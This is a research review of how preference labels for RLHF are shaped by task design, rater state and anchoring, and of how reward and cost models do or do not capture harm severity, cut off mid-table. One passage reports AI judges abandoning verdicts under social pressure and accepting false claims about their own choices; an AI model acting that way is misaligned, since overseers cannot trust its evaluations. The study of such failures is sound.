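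The researchers then used BERT, a small language model, to train a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each version. On test labels from all five versions combined, average accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech, where guessing would score 50%. When judging whether individual tweets were offensive, the classifiers trained on the one-screen labels agreed less with the other four sets (0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) than those four sets agreed with each other (0.86 to 0.90).

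Classifiers trained on labels from one version did no better on test labels from that version than on labels from the others. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues found that reward models did better when evaluated with the kind of feedback they were trained on, whether ratings or comparisons. The layout changed the labels, but there is less evidence here that each version measured something different.

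The evidence that fatigue affected the labels is weak. Classifiers for offensive language did worse on test labels from workers who had already gone through all their tweets once for hate speech, which fatigue may explain. But hate-speech classifiers showed no matching drop when the hate-speech question came last.

### AI judges react differently

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same tweets to seven AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Mistral Large 3. Their 12 task designs combined three choices:

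- The model answered both questions together, with either one first, or answered them separately.
- It saw one tweet at a time or six.
- It gave only labels, or labels with a confidence score.

When a model repeated the same task, its labels typically agreed at 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but agreement fell to 0.76 when the design changed. A developer who only reran the same prompt would therefore overestimate how stable the labels are.

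Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of this range came from the choice of model, with GPT-5.4 applying the label to 18.6% of tweets on average and GPT-4o-mini to 39.8%. The design also mattered. Showing six tweets at once lowered the share labeled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points. Effects also varied between models, and showing six tweets at once raised the share labeled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four.

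The AI models were more sensitive to design than people were. Across the designs without a confidence score, the share labeled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 points for the AI models and 3.3 for Kern and colleagues' workers. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. The comparison is rough because the two groups didn't see the same set of designs. Asking both questions together lowered the share that people labeled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the AI models' share by 2.7 points. Testing a questionnaire on people therefore won't show how an AI judge will respond to it. Reiter and colleagues did not train any models on these labels, so the effect on a reward model is unknown.

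Earlier experiments found anchoring in AI judges that give several scores in one answer. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-4 to score news summaries on four qualities. Its scores for the first two, coherence and then factual consistency, had a correlation of 0.979, against 0.315 for human experts. A good or bad overall impression of a summary could also produce a high correlation, so changing the order of the scores is a more direct test. GPT-3.5's coherence scores correlated with the experts' at 0.400 when it gave them first and 0.368 when it gave them last. The drop is small and both models are old, but the result supports asking for safety and helpfulness scores in separate requests.

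### Is there a preference to measure?

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types by how much they reveal about a rater's values. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. In each example, the same person scored the same response more than once on a 100-point scale.

| Type | What the answer reveals | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Nothing, because the rater has no view and answers only because the task requires it | A chatbot says hello and offers to help | 10, 50, 100 |
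| Constructed preference | Something, but it depends on which consideration comes to mind | A chatbot won't say whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Nothing, because the rater misread or misunderstood the task | A chatbot repeats the user's message word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though it may still be unsettled | A chatbot agrees with a political statement | 63, 85 |

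The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly over time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing for stable preferences by repeating items, rewording them, changing their order and checking whether related answers are consistent with each other. These tests would miss a rater who always reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" when the developer meant "informative", because that rater's answers would be consistent.

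To estimate how common unstable answers are, the researchers counted how often the same person scored two similar prompts, or the responses to them, at least 15 points apart. This happened in 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful prompts were.

Neither figure measures inconsistency alone. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 involved the same response, and 44 of those also came from the same model. In the other 71, raters had scored different responses, so different scores may have been right. In a wider count of PRISM pairs, about 55% were inconsistent, and the rate was nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. That suggests the rate mostly reflects differences between responses.

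The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. The researchers expected raters to score the two prompts differently in four of these pairs. In one of the four, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps about students. Someone who correctly scored the request for personal details 20 points higher still counted as inconsistent in the 35.7%.

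The other three pairs are more informative because one researcher had judged the prompts in each pair to be equivalent. Raters scored them more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. Two prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the one that mentioned "ignoring alarms" had an average harm score of 79.6, against 64.7 for the other. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22.2% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Adding raters would average out the disagreements about the software prompts but not the shift caused by the wording of the reactor prompts. However, only one person judged the prompts equivalent, and raters may have seen a real difference.

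The best evidence of instability comes from the 44 cases with the same prompt, response and model, where the scores still differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. This classification depends heavily on whether they thought anyone could have a preference about the content, and they classified every generic exchange, such as a greeting, as a non-attitude. A misplaced click could produce the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied only inconsistent answers, so their percentages don't show how common each type is in the whole dataset.

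### Inconsistent, or just more discriminating?

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms rater by dividing how much the rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, by how much they varied in random groups of the same number of prompts. The more consistent raters, those with below-median ratios, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistent answers bias harm labels in a permissive direction.

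Scale use offers another explanation. Someone who scores almost everything between 90 and 100 can't score two prompts 15 points apart, so that person will look both strict and consistent. Dividing by the rater's own variation helps here, because the scores barely vary within themes or across them. But it doesn't help with a rater who puts only the harmful prompts near the top. Here are two invented raters:

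| Rater | Self-harm prompts, mildest to worst | Four harmless prompts | Average | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90, 100, 100, 100 | All 0 | 49 | 0.01 |
| Lenient | 20, 40, 60, 80 | All 0 | 25 | 0.67 |

The lenient rater looks much less consistent than the strict one but hasn't given contradictory ratings. The lenient rater distinguishes four degrees of harm among the self-harm prompts, while the strict rater distinguishes two. Prompts on one theme can differ a lot in severity, and the ratio is higher partly because a rater notices those differences. Filtering out raters with high ratios could remove those whose ratings give a reward model the most information about severity.

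The example doesn't prove that scale use explains the real correlation. Repeating prompts would help show whether it does. If raters with high ratios also changed their scores more on the repeats, they really would be less consistent.

The flipped labels are hard to interpret as well. In simulations that drew five raters at a time, using only the more consistent half flipped the labels of 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Some prompts near the threshold of 50 would probably flip with any change of raters, so the researchers needed to compare these counts with the number of flips from a random half. They also didn't train reward models on the filtered data, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve them.

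Screening raters in advance is unlikely to help, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the variation in the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues instead recommend showing each rater 5–8% of items twice, at least 20 items apart. Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Changing the question to fit the formula

If the question shapes the answer, a developer could choose a question whose answers suit the training method. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple driving game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People compared short clips of the vehicle's route.

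Suppose one clip shows the vehicle collecting coins while driving away from its destination, and another shows it heading straight there without collecting any. Most training methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, which is the one with the coins. People might instead judge how far each decision fell short of the best available one, a quantity called regret, and prefer the direct route. A method that assumes the wrong rule will misread their choices. The researchers therefore tried to make people's choices fit each rule:

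| Change | People per group | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's total reward or regret | 39–43 | Clear shift toward the displayed measure |
| Teach people to calculate the measure | 10 | Clear shift toward either rule |
| Teach it in one game, then use another game | 10 | Clear shift toward total reward but not regret |
| Ask which path has "better immediate outcomes" | 9 | Small shift toward total reward |
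| Ask which path "reflects better decision-making" | 9 | No statistically clear shift |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Those participants reported more trouble focusing than those who had learned to calculate total reward. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up made choices fit the regret rule better instead. So a new wording can have an effect its designer didn't intend, although all the wording experiments were small.

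Whether such changes improve the measurement or dictate the answer depends on how developers judge success. The participants had learned the game's scoring rules, so the researchers could check whether a reward function learned from their choices led to good driving. It did so more often after most of the changes. But a better fit to the formula isn't enough, because people who learned to calculate total reward in the same game made choices that fitted the formula better, yet the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly.

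Chatbot developers have no scoring rules to check against. Asking which response "reflects better decision-making" could improve measurement if raters would otherwise disagree about what "better" means. Teaching raters the developer's formula comes closer to telling them what to answer, so a good fit between their answers and the formula would not be evidence that it describes what people value. Developers would need a separate test, such as whether people without that training approve of the resulting model. The distinction between total reward and regret matters little when raters judge single responses, as they usually do, but it could matter in long conversations.

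### Mood and strain

Raters' moods can also affect their labels. One crowdworker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) said they might mark a tweet as not hate speech on a day when the whole world seemed too sensitive. Another had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when doing this kind of work. Individual bad moods would mostly average out over many raters, but a lasting strain would bias the combined labels if it pushed many raters in the same direction.

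In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under sustained distress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation, and they propose a way to look for this bias. If strained raters supply 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting response, its overall vote share rises by 3 points (0.2 × 0.15). A 50% share would become 53%, and the best-fitting reward gap would rise from 0 to 0.12.

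Reinforcement learning can enlarge this small difference. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the comforting response over the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds become 3.3 times as high. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the bias.

One of the audit's five predictions is that raters' preference for validating responses will grow as they see more disturbing material. Only companies with detailed records of their raters could test this. Another is that affected models will be especially validating on prompts about distress, but not on neutral ones. Outsiders can test this on public models, but a positive result might also mean that the company designed its model to behave this way. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and nobody has yet shown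 that strain changes preference labels, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. Rater-state bias is therefore a plausible hypothesis, and the figures in the example are only illustrative.

### Direct evidence of anchoring in preference labels

There is little evidence that anchors change people's preferences between AI responses. None of these studies randomly varied the pair that raters saw first and measured the effect on their next choice. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* cites order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech. Those tasks are similar enough to preference labeling that anchoring is likely there too, but we can't infer the size of the effect from them.

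*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) studied a related effect called choice blindness. Fifty people compared AI responses and then explained each choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person had picked a response that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. After the swap, this person praised the accuracy of the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

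The result shows that people can give reasons for choices they never made, which is a risk for methods that use written explanations to correct scores. It isn't evidence of anchoring, since the swap came after the choice and nobody could see the two responses side by side again. It also doesn't mean that 91% of labels are unreliable. Ordinary retests, like the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, measure reliability better.

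Wu also told fifteen AI judges that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected this false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. Judges accepted it more often when their original preference was weak. When Wu instead put explicit social pressure on the judges to change their minds, the typical judge gave in 91.4% of the time. A follow-up question meant to check a verdict can therefore change it.

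To test how much unstable labels could matter, Wu reversed some of the preferences in an Anthropic dataset and trained reward models on it. Halving the average reward gap took 16% wrong labels in a small model and 33% in a larger one. With 10% wrong, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer might not notice. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed what the models learned, and did much more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest gaps. Anchors, wording and fatigue probably affect close calls most, so they could do more harm than a developer would expect from the number of changed labels. To measure that harm, a developer could randomly assign raters to see mild or extreme examples before judging the same pairs, then train a reward model on each group's answers.

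## What reward models learn about how serious a harm is

A reward model trained on comparisons might not learn how serious a harm is, even if every rater were perfectly consistent. Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so the labels don't show whether a bad answer to one prompt is worse than a bad answer to another.

### What comparisons leave open

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is:

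loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Now add a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The difference inside the loss becomes:

(r(x, chosen) + c(x)) − (r(x, rejected) + c(x)) = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The constant cancels, so the loss stays the same for every pair. A dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves 10,000 of these constants undetermined.

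Suppose one prompt asks for a joke about a colleague, and raters prefer a gentle joke to a rude one. The other prompt is the sleeping-pill question, but this time both responses give a dangerous dose, and raters prefer the one with a warning. Here are two reward models that fit these choices:

| Response | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle joke | 2 | 2 |
| Rude joke | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous dose with a warning | 2 | −8 |
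| Dangerous dose without a warning | 0 | −10 |

Both models have a reward gap of 2 on each prompt, so their loss is 0.13 per pair. But the first model scores a dangerous dose as highly as a gentle joke, while the second scores it 8 points below a rude joke. Collecting more comparisons within each prompt wouldn't favor either model.

Real datasets contain similar pairs. In one example from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), both responses explain how to break into a government database. Annotators labeled both as severely harmful but still marked one as less harmful. In another pair, one response explains how to bribe an official and the other warns that bribery is illegal. Both pairs get the same kind of comparison label, although only the second contains an acceptable answer.

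Labels for the strength of a preference determine the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt but, like plain comparisons, they don't determine the scores themselves. They can still measure severity indirectly when each pair includes a harmless response, such as a refusal. If a refusal scores 0 on every prompt, a lethal answer that is 10 points worse scores −10, and a rude one that is 2 points worse scores −2. But the developer has to assume that all refusals deserve the same score, which is wrong for harmless requests, where a refusal is a bad answer.

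Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change which answers reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling favor. The constant does matter when a developer blocks responses below a fixed score or searches many conversations for the most harmful replies. For training, the main concern is the gap in reward between a safe answer and a lethal one to the same prompt. In a Bradley–Terry model, that gap reflects how consistently annotators prefer the safe answer more than how serious the harm is.

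### How a network fills in the levels

In practice, one network scores every prompt, so what it learns from one pair affects its scores elsewhere. A very simple reward model might add 2 points for a warning and subtract 10 for a dangerous dose. It would give the two sleeping-pill responses −8 and −10, as the second model does. Both contain the dangerous dose, so comparing them could teach the model only the value of the warning. It would have to learn the penalty for the dose from other pairs, in which a response with a dangerous dose lost to one without.

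A reward model can therefore generalize to sensible penalties even though no label specifies their size. But it could also learn a penalty of 10 for insults if raters rejected insulting responses just as consistently. If the data seldom paired a response recommending a dangerous dose with a safe one, the penalty for the dangerous dose might be small. The penalties depend on which pairs the developer collected and which features the network can detect, so they may not match the severity of the harm.

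### Do more people object to worse harms?

If worse responses drew more objections, the share of raters who call a response unsafe could stand in for severity. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides data on this from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one set, 104 American raters judged the final reply in all 350 conversations by answering 16 safety questions. In-house experts separately labeled each conversation's degree of harm as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme.

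Homan and colleagues analyzed 656 conversations with these expert labels, including some from a larger companion set. Raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe when the experts considered it more harmful. The direction of this effect was practically certain, but its size varied between groups. For Indigenous women of average age and education, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" verdict rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones. For White women, it rose by only 11 percentage points. The Indigenous group had just ten raters, so its figures are rough, but they suggest that different pools of raters can give the same harm quite different shares of "unsafe" votes.

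The way DICES counts votes also hides how serious a harm is. It records a rater's overall verdict as "unsafe" if the rater answers "yes" to any of the questions. One question asks whether the reply could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm, and another covers endorsements of brands or celebrities, so a reply with either problem can receive the same number of "unsafe" votes.

Some serious harms are also hard to recognize. The raters' majority verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the 350 conversations. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". Some of the disagreement may reflect different values or stricter expert guidelines, but a harm that only specialists notice will get few votes however serious it is.

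A reward model trained on safe-or-unsafe labels inherits these problems. With the standard loss for yes-or-no labels, the best-fitting harm score is the logarithm of the odds of an "unsafe" vote, ln(p / (1 − p)). Here are three invented responses:

| Response | Share voting "unsafe" | Learned harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Crude insult | 95% | 2.9 |
| Instructions for making a nerve agent | 95% | 2.9 |
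| Confident medical answer with a lethal error | 60% | 0.4 |

The insult and the nerve agent get the same score because both are obviously unsafe. The medical answer scores much lower because many raters miss the error.

However, DICES is an imperfect test of how votes track severity. Aroyo and colleagues use "degree of harm" partly to describe how adversarial a conversation is, but the raters judged only the chatbot's last reply. A very adversarial conversation could end with a harmless reply, which may explain why many raters didn't call the extreme conversations unsafe.

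*PluriHarms* (2026) avoids this mismatch by having 100 participants each rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts directly, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had designed the prompts to cover harm levels from 0 to 1, and these levels correlated with the human ratings at 0.59. Participants disagreed most about prompts designed to be between 0.4 and 0.8. A split vote can therefore indicate a moderate harm, but it could equally come from a very serious harm that half the raters fail to see.

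### Comparing responses to different prompts

One remedy is to have raters compare responses to different prompts, so that the prompts' constants no longer cancel. For example, a developer could ask whether the rude joke or the dangerous dose with a warning is worse. If the rater says the dose is worse, the first model in the earlier example has a loss of 2.13, because it scores the dose 2 points above the joke. The second model has a loss of 0.0003. Enough of these comparisons to link all the prompts would leave one undetermined constant for the whole dataset instead of one per prompt.

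Sun and colleagues used simulations to test comparisons across prompts. An existing reward model served as the rater, with errors added so that it chose wrongly about 30% of the time. They trained some models on 40,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt and others on 40,000 pairs drawn from different prompts. Each model then chose the best of 500 responses to each new prompt. The models trained across prompts chose better responses on both the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets.

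Their explanation is that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify. In one of their calculations, doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. The experiments fit this explanation. Comparing across prompts helped most when the two responses to each prompt were similar, and was hardly needed when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst.

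These results don't show that comparing across prompts teaches a reward model about severity. The test chose among responses to one prompt at a time, so scoring responses correctly relative to those for other prompts couldn't have improved the result. The benefit must have come from better ordering within prompts, probably because the labels were more accurate. The simulated rater could compare any two responses instantly, whereas a person might struggle to say whether a poem is better than an answer about taxes. Comparing harms may be easier, since Thurstone's students were able to compare different crimes.

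Even accurate comparisons across prompts only rank responses, so they don't measure how much worse the dangerous dose is than the rude joke.

### Labeling severity directly

Ji and colleagues asked for severity outright. Their team of more than 28 annotators labeled 265,000 pairs of questions and answers for 19 kinds of harm, with GPT-4 suggesting labels and explaining its reasoning. Each unsafe answer also received one of three severity levels:

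| Level | Typical impact | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact | Simple personal measures |
| Moderate | Serious damage to individuals, possibly death | Government or professional help |
| Severe | Large-scale harm to groups | National or international resources |

This scale measures how many people a harm affects as well as how badly it affects them, so advice that kills one person counts as moderate. The guidelines classify a suggestion to ambush a classmate with an iron rod as minor, on the grounds that it is unlikely to threaten the victim's life. A developer who considers any lethal advice unacceptable would need different levels or would have to treat moderate and severe harms alike.

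The researchers used the severity labels to train a moderation classifier, a model that sorts responses into categories so that a developer can block or flag them. It was 85% accurate overall, but it identified 47% of minor harms, 85% of moderate ones and 64% of severe ones. When it labeled a response severe, it was right 71% of the time.

The three levels didn't enter the reward used in reinforcement learning. For that, Ji and colleagues trained a cost model, a reward model whose scores rise with harmfulness. They describe its loss as a pairwise loss with classification terms added, although the formula they print contains only the classification terms. For each response, the term is:

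loss = −ln σ(s × C)

Here C is the cost score, and s is 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. Adding a constant to the scores now changes the loss. If a harmless response has a cost of −2, the loss is 0.13, and adding 10 to the cost raises the loss to 8.00. The labels therefore give the scores a zero point that separates harmless from harmful. But s is 1 for both minor and severe harms, so these terms don't require a severe harm to score higher than a minor one. A pairwise term would push the more harmful response in each pair to score higher than the other, but not by any set amount.

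The researchers fine-tuned three small Llama-based models using separate helpfulness and cost scores, and the new versions beat the originals on harmlessness in 86.5% to 94.0% of comparisons. Like other comparisons, win rates don't measure how serious a harm is, so making a reply less rude counts as much as making one less deadly.

A developer could instead train a reward model to predict the severity levels, but would have to decide how many points to assign each level. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends this line of work to models that handle images as well as text. It grades harmlessness from −3 for extremely harmful responses to 3 for a convincing argument against the harm, with 0 for a refusal without an explanation. If a developer used these grades directly as rewards, turning a bare refusal into a persuasive one would raise the reward by 3 points, while reducing an extreme harm to a mild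 one would raise it by only 2.

### Rewards that fall as severity rises

OpenAI did put severity into the reward when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that judges the safety of the answer instead of teaching the model to refuse suspicious requests. One reward model scores the response's helpfulness from 0 to 1 and another scores how well it follows OpenAI's written safety policy, also from 0 to 1. The final reward is:

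reward = helpfulness × safety

A fully compliant response has a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation has a score of 0, and borderline violations of low severity fall in between. The helpfulness score also gives credit for safe alternatives and well-explained refusals. With invented scores, four replies to the sleeping-pill question might receive these rewards:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
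|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dose | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague hints about the dose | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Refusal that explains the danger and suggests a noise complaint | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The safety scale has fixed endpoints, so in principle a 0 means the same thing on every prompt. But the formula distinguishes degrees of severity only among the milder violations. A reply that gives a lethal dose for one person and a reply that gives a recipe for a biological weapon can both get 0, and so can a harmless but completely useless reply. A minor but definite violation can also get 0, which again mixes how serious a harm is with how obvious it is. Yuan and colleagues don't explain what labels they used to train the safety scorer, so it's unclear whether the way it scores severity comes from people or AI judges.

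The researchers trained two otherwise similar models, one with the new method and one to refuse unsafe requests. They also compared GPT-5, which was trained with the new method, with o3, an older model trained to refuse. A separate AI judge, without access to the safety policy, graded the harm in each unsafe response as negligible, low, moderate or high. In both comparisons, the unsafe responses from the model trained with the new method were less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

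The percentage of unsafe responses that are severe can fall even when the number of severe responses stays the same. If ten of a model's 20 unsafe responses are severe and it then gives 20 more that are mild, the severe share drops from 50% to 25%. Yuan and colleagues addressed this by also calculating the shares out of all responses, safe or unsafe, on their main set of about 9,000 prompts, and the shift toward milder harm remained.

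Three to five human reviewers also rated each response to 2,000 prompts from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), using their own judgment instead of OpenAI's policy. The new method reduced the share of responses rated 0 by 33% in the controlled comparison, and GPT-5's share was 50% lower than o3's. Average safety rose only slightly, from 2.51 to 2.57 in the controlled comparison and from 2.46 for o3 to 2.59 for GPT-5. Much of the benefit therefore came from having fewer responses rated 0.

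These results, especially the controlled comparison, are good evidence that the whole method made failures less severe. They don't isolate the effect of grading safety by severity, because the new method also taught the model to offer partial answers and rewarded it for helpful refusals, and either of these could make failures less severe. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have needed a third model trained with the same formula but a safety score of only 0 or 1.

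### Testing the scores themselves

A language model can become safer even if its reward model's scores follow severity poorly, so the scores need to be tested separately. Standard benchmarks mostly check only the order of responses, so a reward model that ranks 99 of 100 pairs correctly gets 99% whether its one mistake involves a rude joke or a lethal dose. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes giving some ranking errors more weight than others. The weighted benchmark scores usually predicted the trained language model's performance better than unweighted ones, though sometimes still weakly. However, the weights reflect how much an error harms the training process, not how much the response could harm a person.

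Ji and colleagues came closer to a direct test by having annotators grade the safety of answers and comparing the grades with the cost model's scores. Less safe answers had higher costs, and a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, the annotators' boundary between unsafe and safe answers. The researchers call the scores well calibrated, but they present the relationship as a graph and give no correlation in the main text.

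This result suggests that a reward model can learn degrees of harm without training on severity levels. The model may have learned some of this from comparisons, because the training data also recorded which of two responses was more harmful, and the researchers say they used a pairwise ranking loss. But the pattern could also arise because the worst answers in the test were the most obviously unsafe. To check this, researchers would need to test the model on serious harms that are hard to spot and trivial violations that are easy to spot.

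A brief search of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that reports how closely reward scores follow independent severity ratings, though one may exist. A related paper, *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), examines reward models using several kinds of labels, including harm levels from 0 to 3 defined much like those in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Even if a reward model represents these levels internally, its final score may not be much lower for a severe harm than for a minor one.

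## Where the line between safe and unsafe falls

Even if a reward model's scores tracked severity perfectly, a developer would still have to decide which score separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Comparisons can't determine that score, because when two responses both explain how to drug a dog, one is still marked as better. The Bradley–Terry loss also depends only on the differences between scores, so a score of zero has no particular meaning.

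Researchers sometimes treat a score of zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a harmfulness model that counts every response scoring above zero as harmful, even though the model is trained only with the Bradley–Terry loss, which does not set the boundary at zero.

### Three ways to supply a line

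One remedy is an extra answer option. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters could say that neither response was valid. A similar option for harm would record that both responses fell below the line, but it would replace the comparison, so the data would no longer show which was worse. An ordinary verdict for A would also leave open whether B was acceptable. A separate safe-or-unsafe label for each response avoids both problems:

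| What the rater thinks | Comparison only | With a "neither" option | With separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are safe, A is better | A | A | A; both safe |
| Only A is safe | A | A | A; only A safe |
| Both are unsafe, A is less bad | A | Neither | A; both unsafe |

Developers also have to use the extra answers in training, which Wang and colleagues didn't do with their "neither" verdicts. The remaining remedy is to add coarse absolute labels, such as bad, normal and good, to a set of comparisons, which gives the scores a unit as well as a line between safe and unsafe.

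### Safe RLHF's cost model

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), crowdworkers first labeled each response safe or unsafe, then ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, so one minor problem made it unsafe.

The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels trained a cost model, whose score C rises with harm. If response H is more harmful than response L, the loss is:

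loss = −ln σ(C(H) − C(L)) − ln σ(s(H) × C(H)) − ln σ(s(L) × C(L))

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, with "more harmful" in place of "better". The other two are the label terms that Ji and colleagues later used, where s is 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one.

Suppose both responses to the sleeping-pill question give a dose, and only B includes a warning. Raters call both harmful and consider D worse. The table compares two sets of scores that are equally far apart:

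| Term | D = 3, B = 1 | D = −1, B = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| D is more harmful than B | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| D is harmful | 0.05 | 1.31 |
| B is harmful | 0.31 | 3.05 |
| Total loss | 0.49 | 4.49 |

The ranking term is the same for both sets, but the label terms strongly favor the first. Dai and colleagues point out that a label is also a kind of comparison, with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the line and has a cost of zero. Labeling a response harmful ranks it as worse than the imaginary one, and labeling it harmless ranks it as better.

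If raters disagree about whether an item is safe and every vote enters the training data, the label terms push its score in both directions. With these terms alone, a 50–50 split would put the score at zero, the line between safe and unsafe.

The zero point also affects training. Safe RLHF maximizes helpfulness while trying to keep the average cost below a limit. The algorithm gives harm more weight when the average exceeds the limit and less when it is lower, so moving the zero would change how strongly training punished harm. Because the limit applies to the average, one reply with a cost of 6 could be offset by six with a cost of −1. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to stay below the line but considered that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

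Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.1% for Alpaca-7B to 2.5%. Harmlessness improved much less, as judged by GPT-4, when they replaced the cost model with an ordinary safety classifier, so the rankings seem to have added information that the labels lacked. The cost model put 95.6% of test responses on the correct side of zero in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. By then the researchers had added adversarial prompts and the responses had become safer, so there may have been fewer clear cases.

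### Can a ranking push a safe response over the line?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that a cost model trained on both rankings and safety labels can classify a harmless response as unsafe. When raters compare two harmless responses, the ranking term in the training loss raises the cost of the slightly worse one. In their example, five responses produce ten comparisons but only five labels, so the rankings outweigh the labels. If the safer response has a cost of −0.9, the best-fitting cost for the other is about 0.1, which counts as unsafe.

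However, the counterexample counts each label once, while Dai and colleagues' formula counts both labels again in every comparison. With their formula, the best-fitting cost is −0.45, and adding more comparisons of the same kind doesn't change it. The counterexample therefore doesn't apply to their loss as written.

Pandit and colleagues also show actual mistakes by Safe RLHF's cost model. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the reply said that it can't be done without a lockpick, so the character should call a locksmith or wait. The model gave this reply a score of 0.80, and gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues attribute the mistakes to sensitivity to alarming words, a failure to generalize that could happen with any labels. They chose the cases to illustrate the problem, so it's unclear how common such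 mistakes are.

They propose replacing the rankings with a classifier trained on about 2,500 examples labeled safe or unsafe. The classifier scored both replies as safe and matched human safety judgments about 92% of the time on the researchers' own test set. But they acknowledge that yes-or-no labels don't capture degrees of harm.

### Two anchors instead of one line

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds two boundaries to a set of comparisons, dividing responses into bad, normal and good. Its reward model predicts an average reward r for each response and a spread s, which represents disagreement about it. Comparisons alone can't determine r or s, because adding a constant to every r, or doubling both r and s for every response, would leave the predicted votes unchanged.

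The boundaries remove this freedom. The chance that a response lies above a boundary τ is:

P(above τ) = Φ((r − τ) / s)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given point. Two boundaries give two equations, which is enough to find r and s. With boundaries at −1 and 1, three invented responses work out like this:

| Response | Chance of being above −1 | Chance of being above 1 | r | s |
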